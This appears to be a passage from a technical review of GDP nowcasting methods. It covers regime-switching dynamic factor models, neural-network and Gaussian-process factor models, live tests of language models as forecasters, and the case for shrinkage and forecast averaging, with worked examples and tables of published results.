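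The state follows a Markov chain, which means that the probability of next month's state depends only on this month's. Let p be the probability that an expansion continues for another month and q the probability that a recession does. An expansion then lasts exactly k months with probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p), which gives an average length of

1 / (1 − p)

If an expansion continues into the next month with probability p = 0.97, it lasts 1/0.03 = 33 months on average. If a recession continues with probability q = 0.90, it lasts ten months on average. Camacho and colleagues estimate p = 0.98 and q = 0.85 for the US, which implies that expansions last 50 months on average and recessions just under seven.

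The two averages and two probabilities add at most four parameters to the basic model, fewer than a second factor would. But the data contain few recessions to estimate them from.

### How the filter updates the probability of recession

Suppose that p is 0.97 and q is 0.90, and that after the December data the probability of recession was 10%. Before any January data arrive, the filter allows for a change of state. The economy is in recession in January if it was already in one and stayed there, or if it has just entered one:

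0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.117

The filter then forecasts each series twice, once for each state. Say that it forecasts growth in industrial production of 0.25% in an expansion and −0.75% in a recession, both with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The published figure is −1.0%. The recession forecast gave this figure a probability density of 0.475 and the expansion forecast gave it 0.147, so the figure is 3.2 times as likely in a recession. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the earlier probability:

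(0.117 × 0.475) / (0.117 × 0.475 + 0.883 × 0.147) = 0.30

Within each state, the Kalman filter also updates the factor as in the basic model. The surprise is −0.25 points if the economy is in recession and −1.25 points if it is not. Suppose that after these updates the forecasts of GDP growth, at an annual rate, are −2% for a recession and 2.5% for an expansion. The nowcast is their average, weighted by the probabilities:

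0.30 × (−2) + 0.70 × 2.5 = 1.15

This average of 1.15% minimises the expected squared error, although neither state's forecast is close to it. Not knowing the state adds 0.30 × 0.70 × 4.5² = 4.25 to the variance of the nowcast. If each state's forecast has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the combined forecast has a standard deviation of 2.55 points.

The table continues the example with two more production falls of the same size. It keeps the two GDP forecasts fixed and treats the whole quarter as being in the same state as the latest month.

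| Latest production figure | Probability of recession | GDP nowcast |
|---|---|---|
| None for January yet | 12% | 1.97 |
| January: −1.0% | 30% | 1.15 |
| February: −1.0% | 57% | −0.06 |
| March: −1.0% | 78% | −1.02 |

The second fall lowers the nowcast by 1.21 points, compared with 0.82 for the first, because it comes when the state is most uncertain. If production had grown by 0.25% in February, the probability of recession would have fallen to 16% and the nowcast would have risen to 1.79. In the basic model, the response to a surprise of a given size does not depend on whether earlier data were weak.

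Quarterly GDP growth depends on five months of monthly growth, so the model of Camacho and colleagues tracks 32 possible sequences of expansion and recession. Each new month would double that number, so they use an approximation that Chang-Jin Kim proposed in 1994, which merges sequences that differ only in their oldest month and weights them by their probabilities.

As a shortcut, many researchers estimate a linear factor first and then fit a switching model to it. Bajaña-Villagómez and colleagues did this for their index of Ecuador's economy and allowed recessions to differ in depth. An earlier study by Camacho and colleagues found that estimating the factor and the switching model together worked better than the shortcut.

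### Dating recessions sooner

A model can identify recessions well without reducing errors in GDP nowcasts, so the two abilities need separate tests. The standard recession dates for the United States come from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation. Its committee announces the start and end of each recession, usually many months afterwards.

Camacho and colleagues tested their model on data vintages from 1976 to 2017, using employment, industrial production, income and sales. They measured the average squared difference between the model's recession probability and the NBER's classification, counted as 1 for a recession and 0 for an expansion. The model scored 0.052 when it used each series as soon as it was available. A forecaster who gave a probability of 12% every month would have scored about 0.10 if 12% of months were recessions. Using the newest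 data reduced the score by more than 35% compared with versions updated only when all four series were complete. The St. Louis Fed's chart has a two-month delay because it also requires complete data. Adding quarterly GDP to the model did not help, giving a score of 0.055.

Camacho and colleagues also derive how much a month's data should reveal about the state. With φ = 0, the log odds of the true state rise on average by

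(μ₀ − μ₁)² / (2 × (σ² + 1/S))

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the two averages and σ² is the variance of the factor's own shocks. S adds up, over the series already published, the squared loading divided by the idiosyncratic variance. Take averages of 1 and −1, σ² = 1, and series with loadings of 1 and a noise variance of 1.5, as in some of the paper's simulations. One series then multiplies the odds of the true state by 2.2 in a typical month, and four series multiply them by 4.3. Even an unlimited number would multiply them by only 7.4, because a bad month can also occur in an expansion. More indicators speed up the detection of a recession, but the model may still need several months of data.

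The US recession of 2007 to 2009 shows how long detection can take. Doz, Ferrara and Pionnier (2020), in *Business cycle dynamics after the Great Recession*, used GDP and four monthly series in a model with switching averages, switching volatility and a drifting trend. They counted a recession as detected once its probability had stayed above 70% for three months in a row. In real time, the model would have detected the start in October 2008, two months before the NBER announced it, and the end in October 2009, eleven months before the NBER did. But the model dated the start to November 2007, so it would have detected the recession 11 months late. The NBER also deliberately waits until the evidence is clear, so a model can easily be faster.

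Indicators that turn early can help more. In July 2008, a model for Germany built from series such as new orders and business expectations would have given a probability of almost 100% that the economy would be in recession in October. Most professional forecasters did not predict a recession until November, according to *Predicting Ordinary and Severe Recessions with a Three-State Markov-Switching Dynamic Factor Model* (Carstensen, Heinrich and colleagues, 2017). The model also gave a false alarm in 2005.

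### Errors in GDP nowcasts

Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, compared US forecasts using only the data available at the time, and scored expansions and recessions separately. They found recessions much harder to forecast. According to a summary by Carstensen and colleagues, factor models with regime switching were by far the most successful in recessions and even beat the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters.

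Carstensen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for Germany from 2001 to mid-2016, with real-time data. Each month, they used an algorithm to select six of 35 indicators and estimated one factor from these, with one, two or three states. They then regressed GDP growth on its previous value, the factor and, for the switching models, the probability of recession. The table shows the RMSE of the nowcasts divided by that of an autoregression.

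| Quarters | Linear factor | Two states | Three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Recessions | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Expansions | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Letting the linear model switch between expansion and recession states lowered its RMSE by 14% overall, 21% in recessions and 10% in expansions. The improvement in expansions makes the result more convincing, because a model that always nowcast lower growth would look better in recessions but worse in expansions.

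But there were only 11 recession quarters, and one of them probably accounts for much of the gain. The switching models nowcast the collapse in the first quarter of 2009 almost exactly, while the linear model got its timing right but greatly underestimated its depth. Carstensen and colleagues tested each model against the autoregression, not the linear factor model, so it is unknown whether the 14% gain is statistically significant. Switching also made forecasts less accurate at longer horizons. Three quarters ahead, the two-state model's errors were 31% larger than the autoregression's, while the linear factor model's were 6% smaller.

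The third state separates severe recessions from ordinary ones. *Measuring and predicting heterogeneous recessions* (2013) found that three such states also describe monthly industrial production better than two. Because the German sample included the slump of 2008 and 2009, the two-state model's recession state became so extreme that the model missed milder recessions. It gave the recessions that began in January 1995 and September 2002 probabilities below 40%, while the three-state model gave them more than 90%. The journal version, *Predicting ordinary and severe recessions with a three-state Markov-switching dynamic factor model* (2020), also stresses this advantage. But dating recessions better barely changed the GDP nowcasts, and the three-state model's errors were slightly larger in recessions.

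The US results of Doz and colleagues are less favourable to switching. They compared their switching model with a linear one that used the same five series, on vintages starting in January 2007. The table shows the switching model's RMSE divided by the linear model's. The first three rows are nowcasts made during the quarter, and the rest are forecasts made before it began.

| Months before the GDP release | Q4 2007–Q2 2009 | 2011–2017 |
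|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

During the recession, the switching model had larger errors than the linear one at every stage of the quarter, and it was clearly more accurate only six months before the release. The recession covers seven quarters, too few for a significance test, but the figures do not support the paper's general conclusion that switching improved GDP forecasts in the recession. The authors attribute the gains after 2011 to the drifting trend, which the linear model lacked.

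The model's nowcasts may have been poor because it detected the recession late. As long as the model gives a high probability to an expansion, the expansion average pulls its nowcast up. The model would have signaled the recession in October 2008, when most of the quarters in the test were already over or under way.

The updated paper *Switching Macroeconomic Growth and Volatility* (Doz, Ferrara and Pionnier, 2025) evaluates probability forecasts made six months before each GDP release from 2007 to 2019. One test scores forecasts of the level that growth should fall below one time in ten. On this test, the full model scored 16% better than a linear model without a drifting trend and 17% better than a model in which only average growth switches. The forecasts improved on the linear model only when volatility could switch too, because switching the average alone exaggerated the risk of very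 low growth about as much as the linear model understated it.

### Few recessions to learn from

The United States had seven recessions between 1970 and 2019, lasting 83 months in total. France had only four between 1970 and the pandemic, according to its business cycle dating committee (Aviat, Bec and colleagues, 2021). Parameters that apply only to recessions have to be estimated from these few episodes.

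The estimates show the resulting uncertainty. In the 2025 model in which only the average switches, the 95% interval for μ runs from −0.76 to −0.33 in recessions. In expansions it runs from 0.01 to 0.05, less than a tenth as wide. In the German two-state model, the probability that an expansion continues is 0.97, with a standard error of 0.02. Moving that probability down or up by one standard error changes the average length of an expansion from 33 months to 20 or 100. For recessions the probability is 0.79, with a standard error of 0.13, and the same calculation gives average lengths of three to 12 months.

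A third state makes this problem worse. For Germany, the estimated probability that a severe recession continues is 0.66, with a standard error of 0.51, so the data contain almost no information about how long such a recession lasts. In real time, the three-state model was erratic before 2008. Statistical criteria first favoured it in November and December 2008, after the severe recession had begun.

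Adding more series to a regime-switching model does not increase the number of recessions in the data. *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data* uses the components of GDP and industry-level data on production, employment and hours, but these all cover the same business cycles. *Estimation and Inference for High Dimensional Factor Model with Regime Switching* (2022) lets the loadings of a large US panel change between expansion and recession. The paper suggests that some of its 106 series may not have changed at every official turning point, or may have changed at other times. If so, a model that lets all the loadings switch estimates many changes that did not happen.

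Supporters can reply that an error in the recession average affects the nowcast only in proportion to the probability of recession. Suppose growth varies from one recession to the next with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of seven recessions then has a standard error of 0.57 points, and an error of that size changes the nowcast by only 0.17 points when the probability of recession is 30%. Even when a recession is certain, this error raises the forecast's standard deviation only from 1.5 to 1.6 points. The next recession may be unlike the average one, which is a larger problem, but the monthly indicators can partly correct for that as they arrive.

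A linear model must also be estimated from few recessions, and it compensates by assuming that GDP responds to the factor in strict proportion, however large the fall. A Bayesian forecaster can instead use the historical record to stabilise the switching model. In one version of their model, Doz and colleagues start with an average recession length of about 12 months, because seven recessions ended over 83 months of recession, and let the data change that estimate only slightly.

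### What a linear factor already captures

A linear factor also falls when the indicators fall, and it recovers in a similar way. In a two-state chain, the expected distance from the long-run average shrinks each month to p + q − 1 times its previous size, where p and q are the probabilities of staying in each state. With probabilities of 0.97 and 0.90, this is 0.87, the same as in a linear autoregression with a coefficient of 0.87. Once the state is known, the two models can therefore forecast the same average path, but new data change their estimates in different ways.

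This difference can be small for identifying recessions. Camacho and colleagues compared their switching model's factor in randomly chosen pairs of recession and expansion months. With revised data, the factor was lower in the recession month 94% of the time, the same as for a linear factor. The switching model had the advantage of turning the factor into a probability of recession.

Other methods can also produce a recession probability. *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting* (2023) combines factors with a few selected individual indicators, without a hidden state. Of the models compared, this combination nowcast GDP most accurately in crises, and a version that predicts the NBER's recession dates directly was best at distinguishing recessions from expansions.

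GDP announcements alone may be enough to date recessions. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) constructs 4,356 indicators from GDP vintages and finds that they are a reliable basis for identifying US recessions. With so many indicators and so few recessions, though, some would fit the past well by chance.

Regime switching can improve a GDP nowcast even if it ranks months no better than a linear factor, because the nowcast also needs the size of the fall. A linear factor can be lowest in the right months and still imply too small a decline, as it did for Germany in early 2009. The German regression could use past GDP to estimate how much weight to give the recession probability. In the US model, the weight follows from the estimated averages of the two states, so an error in the recession average carries over into the nowcast. The US model also had no leading indicators.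 Doz and colleagues suggest adding some, since their forecasts for 2008 and 2009 would have improved most if the model had detected the recession earlier.

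## The case for nonlinear factors, neural networks and language models

A regime-switching model can represent only the nonlinearity its designer built into it, such as two averages for the factor. Economists who favour machine learning prefer to start with a flexible function and let the data determine its shape. If output responds more strongly to slumps than to booms, or if interest rates stop falling near zero, the estimated function should reflect this without anyone having specified it.

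### How an autoencoder replaces the linear link

A factor model needs a link from the series to the factors, to estimate the factors, and another from the factors back to the series:

factors = G(series)

series = F(factors) + idiosyncratic components

With principal components, both links are linear. *Deep Dynamic Factor Models* (Andreini, Izzo and Ricco, 2020) instead uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its inputs after passing them through a narrow middle layer. If that layer has three neurons, the network must reconstruct more than 100 series from three numbers, which are the factors. It can do this only to the extent that the series move together.

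Each neuron in the layers before the middle one computes

output = tanh(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the outputs of the previous layer, or the series themselves in the first layer, and the w's and b are parameters. For small values, tanh is almost a straight line: tanh(0.2) is 0.20. For large ones it flattens out, with tanh(2) at 0.96 and tanh(4) at 1.00, so doubling a large shock hardly changes the output. Without the tanh, the layers would reduce to a single set of weighted averages, and the network would find the same factors as principal components, up to a recombination. With enough neurons, a network can approximate any continuous function, but nothing guarantees that the estimation will find the right weights.

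Andreini and colleagues made only G nonlinear in the version they tested. F was still linear, so each series responded to the factors in proportion. The factors followed a linear autoregression, and the Kalman filter updated them after each release. Once the parameters are fixed, a surprise twice as large therefore moves the nowcast twice as far, as in the basic model. The neural network affects the nowcast only through the loadings and dynamics it helps to estimate.

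### The US test of 2006 to 2020

The test used 128 monthly US indicators, two business surveys and GDP, in the vintages available at the time, from January 2006 to May 2020. It therefore includes the financial crisis but not the collapse of GDP in the second quarter of 2020, because BEA did not publish that figure until July. The benchmarks were linear factor models with two and three factors, estimated by maximum likelihood. The table shows each model's RMSE for GDP growth divided by that of an autoregression.

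| Weeks before the GDP release | Deep factor model | Linear, 2 factors | Linear, 3 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 26 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

A quarter begins about 17 weeks before its first GDP release, so the first three rows are forecasts from before the quarter started. In those rows the deep model's errors were 7 to 9% smaller than those of the better linear model, its largest lead. During the quarter the lead fell from 6% to 2%, and two weeks before the release the deep model only matched the linear model with three factors. Andreini and colleagues report no significance tests.

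The linear models were reasonable versions of the basic model, but they lacked the drifting trend and lead-lag dynamics that later improved US nowcasts. They also had a fixed number of factors, whereas the deep model's number of factors and lags could change as new data came in. Some of the deep model's advantage may come from this flexibility rather than from the neural network.

### A separate curve for every series

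A more recent model makes F nonlinear and keeps the rest simple. Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model*, let each series respond to the factors along its own curve:

seriesᵢₜ = gᵢ(fₜ) + eᵢₜ

The factors follow an ordinary autoregression with four lags. The prior for each curve is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that similar values of the factor produce similar responses. With one factor, the prior correlation between the responses at two values f and f′ is

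exp(−(f − f′)² / (2ℓ²))

The length scale ℓ determines how quickly the curve can bend. If ℓ is 1, the responses at 0 and −0.5 have a correlation of 0.88, so data from normal quarters help estimate the response in slightly weak ones. The responses at 0 and −3 have a correlation of only 0.01, so a series can behave differently in a deep slump.

This flexibility is a drawback when the factor is far from any value in the sample. The curve then returns to its prior mean of zero, which implies average growth, whereas a linear model would extrapolate the fall.

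Chernis and colleagues tested the model on 105 quarterly US series, forecasting GDP, payroll employment, consumer prices and the Federal Reserve's policy rate from 1992 to 2023. They graded the joint density forecasts with the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several targets. The benchmark was a linear model with four factors and stochastic volatility, which is harder to beat on density forecasts than a model with constant variances. One quarter ahead, the best Gaussian-process model scored 14% better than the benchmark over the full period and about 9% better up to 2019. Up to 2007 it scored only 1% better, while a linear model with two factors scored 4% better. Some of the gain in the longer samples may therefore come from using two factors instead of four.

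The gains were also uneven across targets. For the policy rate, the best nonlinear model improved the one-quarter forecast by almost 14%, a statistically significant gain. The rate was close to zero for much of the period and could hardly fall further, so a linear model describes it badly. The best improvement for GDP was 7%, which was not significant, and employment forecasts did not improve. After the extreme swings of 2020, however, the nonlinear model's density forecasts for GDP were more concentrated around actual growth than the linear model's.

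These forecasts used complete quarterly data, with no ragged edge or monthly releases, so they don't show whether the curves would still help late in a quarter, when the deep factor model had lost most of its lead.

The test also compared two versions of the curves, one that lets the factors interact and a simpler one that adds up a separate curve for each factor. Interactions made little difference to accuracy but require a lot of computation. With eight factors and four building blocks per factor, the interactive version needs 4⁸ = 65,536 terms per series. The additive version needs 64, even with eight blocks per factor.

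### A neural network for GDP's loadings

A hybrid approach is to keep a linear factor model for the indicators and use a neural network only for GDP. *Bridging Dynamic Factor Models and Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Nowcasting GDP* extracts one factor from each group of indicators and then nowcasts

GDP growthₜ = αₜ + β₁ₜf₁ₜ + … + βₖₜfₖₜ

The network computes α and the β's from the last 15 months of indicators, so GDP's response to the factors can change with the state of the economy. It handles irregular publication dates by fitting a smooth curve through each indicator's published values and solving a differential equation to update its internal state continuously along these curves.

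The paper tested this on South Korea, with 33 indicators from 2002 to 2021, and the United Kingdom, with 20 from 1996 to 2017. The benchmark was a simple version of the models central banks use, with one factor per group and one lag. The table shows mean squared errors for GDP growth. The last two rows show results for the same network with its equation solved by two different numerical methods, the Runge–Kutta method, which makes four calculations per step, and the Euler method, which makes one.

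| Model | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Basic factor model | 1.50 | 0.030 |
| Hybrid, Runge–Kutta | 0.51 | 0.007 |
| Hybrid, Euler | 1.55 | 0.099 |

The headline result is a reduction of 66% for South Korea and 77% for the United Kingdom. These gains are fragile because they depend heavily on the numerical method. With the Euler method, the hybrid was slightly worse than the factor model in South Korea and more than three times as bad in the United Kingdom.

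Much of the Korean gain also comes from the first three quarters of 2020, when the mean squared error was 4.63 for the factor model and 0.99 for the hybrid. The paper does not give the dates of its test period. If that period covered 11 quarters, those three would account for the entire gain.

A further experiment deleted some of the indicator data at random. With 20% of the Korean data deleted, the hybrid's error more than doubled to 1.19, while the factor model's fell slightly to 1.39. The paper concludes that the hybrid handles missing data better because it still had the smaller error, but the hybrid's lead shrank from 66% to 15%.

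### Machine learning in Singapore

In *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) compared several families of machine-learning methods for nowcasting Singapore's quarterly GDP growth, using about 70 variables. The nowcasts cover the 26 quarters from the first quarter of 2017 to the second quarter of 2023. Penalised linear regressions, methods that combine the variables into a few components, and neural networks typically had errors 40 to 60% smaller than those of a random walk, an autoregression and a factor model.

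This factor model was a weak benchmark. Attolico calls it "light". It takes principal components from quarterly data and does not use the Kalman filter, so it cannot take in monthly releases as they arrive. One of the winning families includes principal component regression, which also predicts GDP from principal components. If such a similar method did much better, the benchmark was probably poorly specified.

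The results also give only weak evidence that nonlinearity improves nowcasts. Penalised regressions are linear, yet they were among the methods with large gains. Random forests and boosted trees, which are highly nonlinear, do not appear in Attolico's summary of the most successful families of methods.

### Small quarterly samples

The usual objection to flexible methods is that there are too few GDP observations to estimate them. A small network with 70 inputs and ten neurons in one hidden layer has 721 parameters. Attolico had 108 quarters of data at the start of the Singapore test and had to choose each model's settings on a validation window of 12 quarters. The bias-variance argument for small models implies that an unrestricted network of this size would mostly fit noise.

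Supporters reply that such networks are always estimated with regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its sample. Andreini and colleagues added random noise to the data on every pass, with about the same variance as the idiosyncratic components, to keep the network from memorising particular months. Training of the Korean and British hybrid stopped once its error on held-back data had not improved for five rounds. In the Gaussian-process model, the prior favours smooth curves, and each curve's shape is controlled by only one variance and one length scale per factor.

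A monthly panel also contains far more data than the GDP series. From 1980 to 2005, 130 complete monthly series would provide about 40,000 values, compared with 104 quarterly GDP figures. A first layer of 50 neurons would have 6,550 parameters, which is a large number relative to the GDP series but not to the panel. As in a linear model, GDP needs only one loading per factor.

This reply is strongest for the link from the series to the factors, which the whole panel helps to estimate. It is weaker when GDP's own link to the factors is curved or changing, because the other series provide little information about that link. As with drifting loadings, the evidence comes mostly from a few recessions. Regularisation prevents the model from overfitting those recessions, but it does so by keeping the curve close to its prior shape in the range where nonlinearity would matter most.

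### Why old data cannot test a language model

Language models avoid this problem in estimation, because their developers train them on huge amounts of text rather than on a GDP series. With web search, they can also use information that no monthly indicator contains yet. In 2020, professional analysts beat the Dutch factor model partly because they knew about the lockdowns, which a language model could also read about.

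The small sample returns when forecasters want to measure accuracy. A researcher can estimate a factor model on the vintage of any past date, and it will contain no later information. A language model trained in 2025 has probably read what US growth was in 2009, along with years of commentary about the recession. If it "nowcasts" 2009 accurately, it may simply be remembering the answer. Economists call this training-data contamination. Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date only partly solves the problem, according to research cited by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*

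A valid test therefore needs figures that the statistical office has not yet published when the model answers. This condition is even stricter for a model with web search, which can look up any published number. Zhao and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-5 keep estimating GDP growth for the first quarter of 2026 for five days after the first release. Its estimates moved from a range of 2.1% to 2.3% to the published 2.0%.

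### A live test of four language models

Zhao and colleagues collected hourly nowcasts of 16 US indicators for releases from December 2025 to May 2026. They tested GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, all with web search. The main benchmark was the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of professional economists.

Their overall score weights each indicator by how strongly its surprises have moved the stock market. A score of 0 matches the consensus, and higher is better. GPT-5 scored 0.004, statistically tied with the consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Qwen3 model scored about −0.03, while the smaller Qwen3 model and a simple time-series model scored −0.12. But GDP has only 8% of the weight, compared with 33% for consumer prices, so the score mostly reflects other indicators.

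For GDP, three of the four language models improved slightly on the consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse, mainly because it predicted 4.24% growth for the fourth quarter of 2025, when the consensus was 2.8% and the first official figure was 1.4%.

The comparison between language models and a strong factor model rests on a single release. Zhao and colleagues used prices from the prediction market Polymarket to simulate betting one dollar an hour on the range of growth for the first quarter of 2026. The New York Fed's factor model earned the highest return. The two Qwen3 models came next, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which narrowly beat the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow. GPT-5 also made a profit.

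These returns are a poor measure of accuracy. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets in the March window, but a single GDP figure decided them all. The winning range was 2.0% to 2.5%, and growth came in at its lower edge. A forecaster who bet on a nowcast of 1.9% would have lost every time despite missing by only 0.1 points, while one who bet on 2.4% would have won. Returns were also higher for forecasters who chose the right range early, when it was cheap.

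Language models can access the Federal Reserve banks' nowcasts online, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether the models copied them. The models' final GDP nowcasts typically differed from GDPNow by 0.75 standard deviations of the usual release surprise, and from the New York Fed's nowcast by 1.66. Their daily revisions were only weakly correlated with those of the published nowcasts. This makes direct copying unlikely, though the models may have used the published nowcasts as one source among many.

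In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested a team of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, with one coordinating the work, one doing research and one checking it. The team scored 0.020, compared with −0.080 for the same model working alone. It correctly predicted the direction of the surprise in 54% of releases, compared with 38% for the single model, but it also stayed much closer to the consensus, with an average predicted surprise about a quarter as large.

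The live record will remain short for a long time. The main test covers only two quarters of GDP, and hourly nowcasts or more indicators do not add GDP outcomes. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues tested their model on 80 quarters, which would take 20 years to collect live. All four language models in the main test date from 2025, and their developers have already released successors.

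## The case for shrinking or averaging instead of choosing

A forecaster who considers adding a second factor or a drifting trend usually compares a model that includes it with one that doesn't, and chooses between them. Supporters of shrinkage and averaging think this choice is unnecessary. Shrinkage keeps the extra parameters but pulls them towards the values they have in a simpler model. Averaging combines the nowcasts of several models.

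### How shrinkage works

Suppose a forecaster adds a factor to the GDP equation. Before looking at the data, the forecaster assumes that its coefficient is probably close to zero, with a variance of τ² around zero. This assumption is called a prior. Least squares then gives an estimate b with a sampling variance of s². Bayes' rule combines the two:

estimate = w × b + (1 − w) × 0, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

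If τ is 0.2, b is 0.5 and s is 0.3, then w is 0.31 and the estimate is 0.15. With four times as much data and the same b, s would fall to 0.15, w would rise to 0.64 and the estimate would rise to 0.32. The small and large models are the two extremes, because a prior variance of zero removes the factor and a very large one gives the least-squares estimate.

The earlier example, with ten extra coefficients and 80 quarters of data, shows how much shrinking or averaging can help. The table gives the mean squared error in new quarters, assuming the ten indicators are uncorrelated. The fourth column uses the best w for each row, and the last uses w = 0.39 in every row.

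| Variance the ten terms really explain | Small model | Large model | Shrunk, best w | Shrunk, w = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| 0.15 | 2.00 | 2.08 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 0.30 | 2.00 | 1.91 | 1.82 | 1.84 |

In the middle row, the shrunk model beats both alternatives. Using a somewhat wrong w also costs much less than choosing the wrong model.

### Shrinking a drift to zero

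For a drifting parameter, the forecaster shrinks the variance of its steps. Bitto and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2016), in *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework*, write a drifting coefficient as

βₜ = β + √θ × Wₜ

where W is a random walk whose steps have a variance of 1. The coefficient's own steps then have a variance of θ. If θ is zero, the second term disappears and the coefficient is constant. If θ is 0.0001, the coefficient typically moves by about 0.09 over 80 quarters, and if θ is 0.01, by about 0.9.

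A prior concentrated near θ = 0 pulls the model towards constant parameters. The popular inverse gamma prior can't do this because it gives almost no probability to values near zero, which forces some drift on every coefficient. Bitto and Frühwirth-Schnatter replace it with a prior that has a sharp peak at zero and fat tails, which removes small drifts but leaves large ones mostly intact. In their model of German share returns, only a small fraction of the 406 coefficients changed over time. The US model of Antolin-Diaz and colleagues also relies on shrinkage.

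A single θ covers the whole sample, so a coefficient shrunk to a constant is constant in every period. *Triple the gamma* (2019) calls this an important limitation of its own prior. *The Dynamic Triple Gamma Prior as a Shrinkage Process Prior* (2023) lets the amount of shrinkage vary over time, so a coefficient can stay constant for years and then change quickly.

Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *Time-Varying Parameters as Ridge Regressions*, shows that a regression with a penalty on changes in the coefficient gives the same kind of estimate. With one coefficient, it minimises

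Σ(yₜ − xₜβₜ)² + λ Σ(βₜ − βₜ₋₁)²

The penalty λ is the variance of the shocks to y divided by the variance of the coefficient's steps. A very large λ makes the coefficient constant, while a λ near zero lets it change every period to fit the noise. In an example in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a model with λ near zero explained 99.5% of the variance in the sample.

### The arithmetic of averaging

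If two models are identical except that one has an extra coefficient, averaging their nowcasts with weight w on the larger model and 1 − w on the smaller one is the same as multiplying that coefficient by w. Averaging can also combine models that have no common equation, such as a regime-switching model and a neural network.

If two unbiased nowcasts have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

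(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

With a correlation of 0.6, the average has 80% of the variance of either nowcast, and its RMSE is about 11% lower. For n such nowcasts the variance is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten models reduces the error variance to 64% of a single model's, and adding more models can't reduce it below 60%. With a correlation of 0.95, averaging removes at most 5% of the variance. Factor models estimated on similar data may well have errors this highly correlated.

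Averaging can also be worse than using the better model alone. With two models and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, this happens once the weaker model's RMSE is more than 23% above the better one's. With a correlation of 0.9, a gap of just over 5% is enough. But to avoid the loss, the forecaster has to know in advance which model is better.

Averaging also does not remove a bias that all the models share. If every model in the pool misses a slowdown in trend growth, as the basic US model did after 2010, their average will be persistently too high. A forecaster can sometimes correct such errors afterwards. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) revisits the example that Bates and Granger used to start this literature in 1969, an average of two forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. The average was more accurate than either forecast, but its errors had an autocorrelation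 of about 0.54. With that autocorrelation, adjusting each month's average for half of the previous month's error would reduce the error variance by about 29%, though a forecaster in 1953 would not have known the autocorrelation in advance.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

If one model is more accurate, it should in theory get more weight. In the example with a correlation of 0.6 and a 23% gap in RMSE, an equal-weight average is as accurate as the better model. The best weights, 75% on the better model and 25% on the other, would reduce the error variance by 6%.

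But the weight must be estimated, and estimating it from T past nowcasts raises the error variance by a fraction of about 1/T. With 16 quarters, that is 6%, which cancels the 6% gain. Combining ten models requires estimating nine free weights, which would raise the error variance by about 23% with 40 quarters.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the repeated success of simple averages to this estimation error. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2014), in *The Forecast Combination Puzzle*, show that estimating the weights can also bias a combination of unbiased forecasts, and that the combination may not beat the original forecasts. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), equal weights are exactly optimal when all the models have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation.

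Equal-weight averages remain hard to beat, even with recent machine learning. *The Simulacrum* (2026) tests a neural network trained to combine two families of forecasting models on a large public collection of time series. The network beat the equal-weight average of the two families in only about 49 to 59% of cases, depending on the data set.

### Pooling or selecting for German GDP

In *Pooling versus model selection for nowcasting with many predictors* (2009), Kuzin, Marcellino and Schumacher compared model averaging with model selection for nowcasting German GDP. They used 111 monthly indicators in 222 single-indicator regressions, half of which also included past GDP growth, and 168 factor models with up to six factors. They tested the models in pseudo real time over the 32 quarters from 2000 to 2007.

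They tested selecting a model by an information criterion, selecting one by its errors over the previous four quarters, and averaging all the models. They averaged within each of the two groups of models first, so that the larger group would not dominate. The table shows mean squared errors for the current quarter, divided by those from simply forecasting average growth.

| Method | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
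|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-indicator model in hindsight | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Best factor model in hindsight | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Single indicator, selected by criterion | 1.50 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Single indicator, selected by past errors | 0.99 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Factor models, selected by criteria (mean of four versions) | 0.87 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| All models, equal weights | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
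| All models, weighted by past errors | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Good models existed, but these selection methods did not find them in time. The average weighted by past errors beat 93 to 98% of the single-indicator models and 86 to 92% of the factor models. It was about as accurate as the equal-weight average.

Kuzin and colleagues also report that selecting factor models by their past errors worked well. However, all six figures for this method, for both nowcasts and forecasts, are identical to those for the median of the factor models, so one row was probably copied by mistake.

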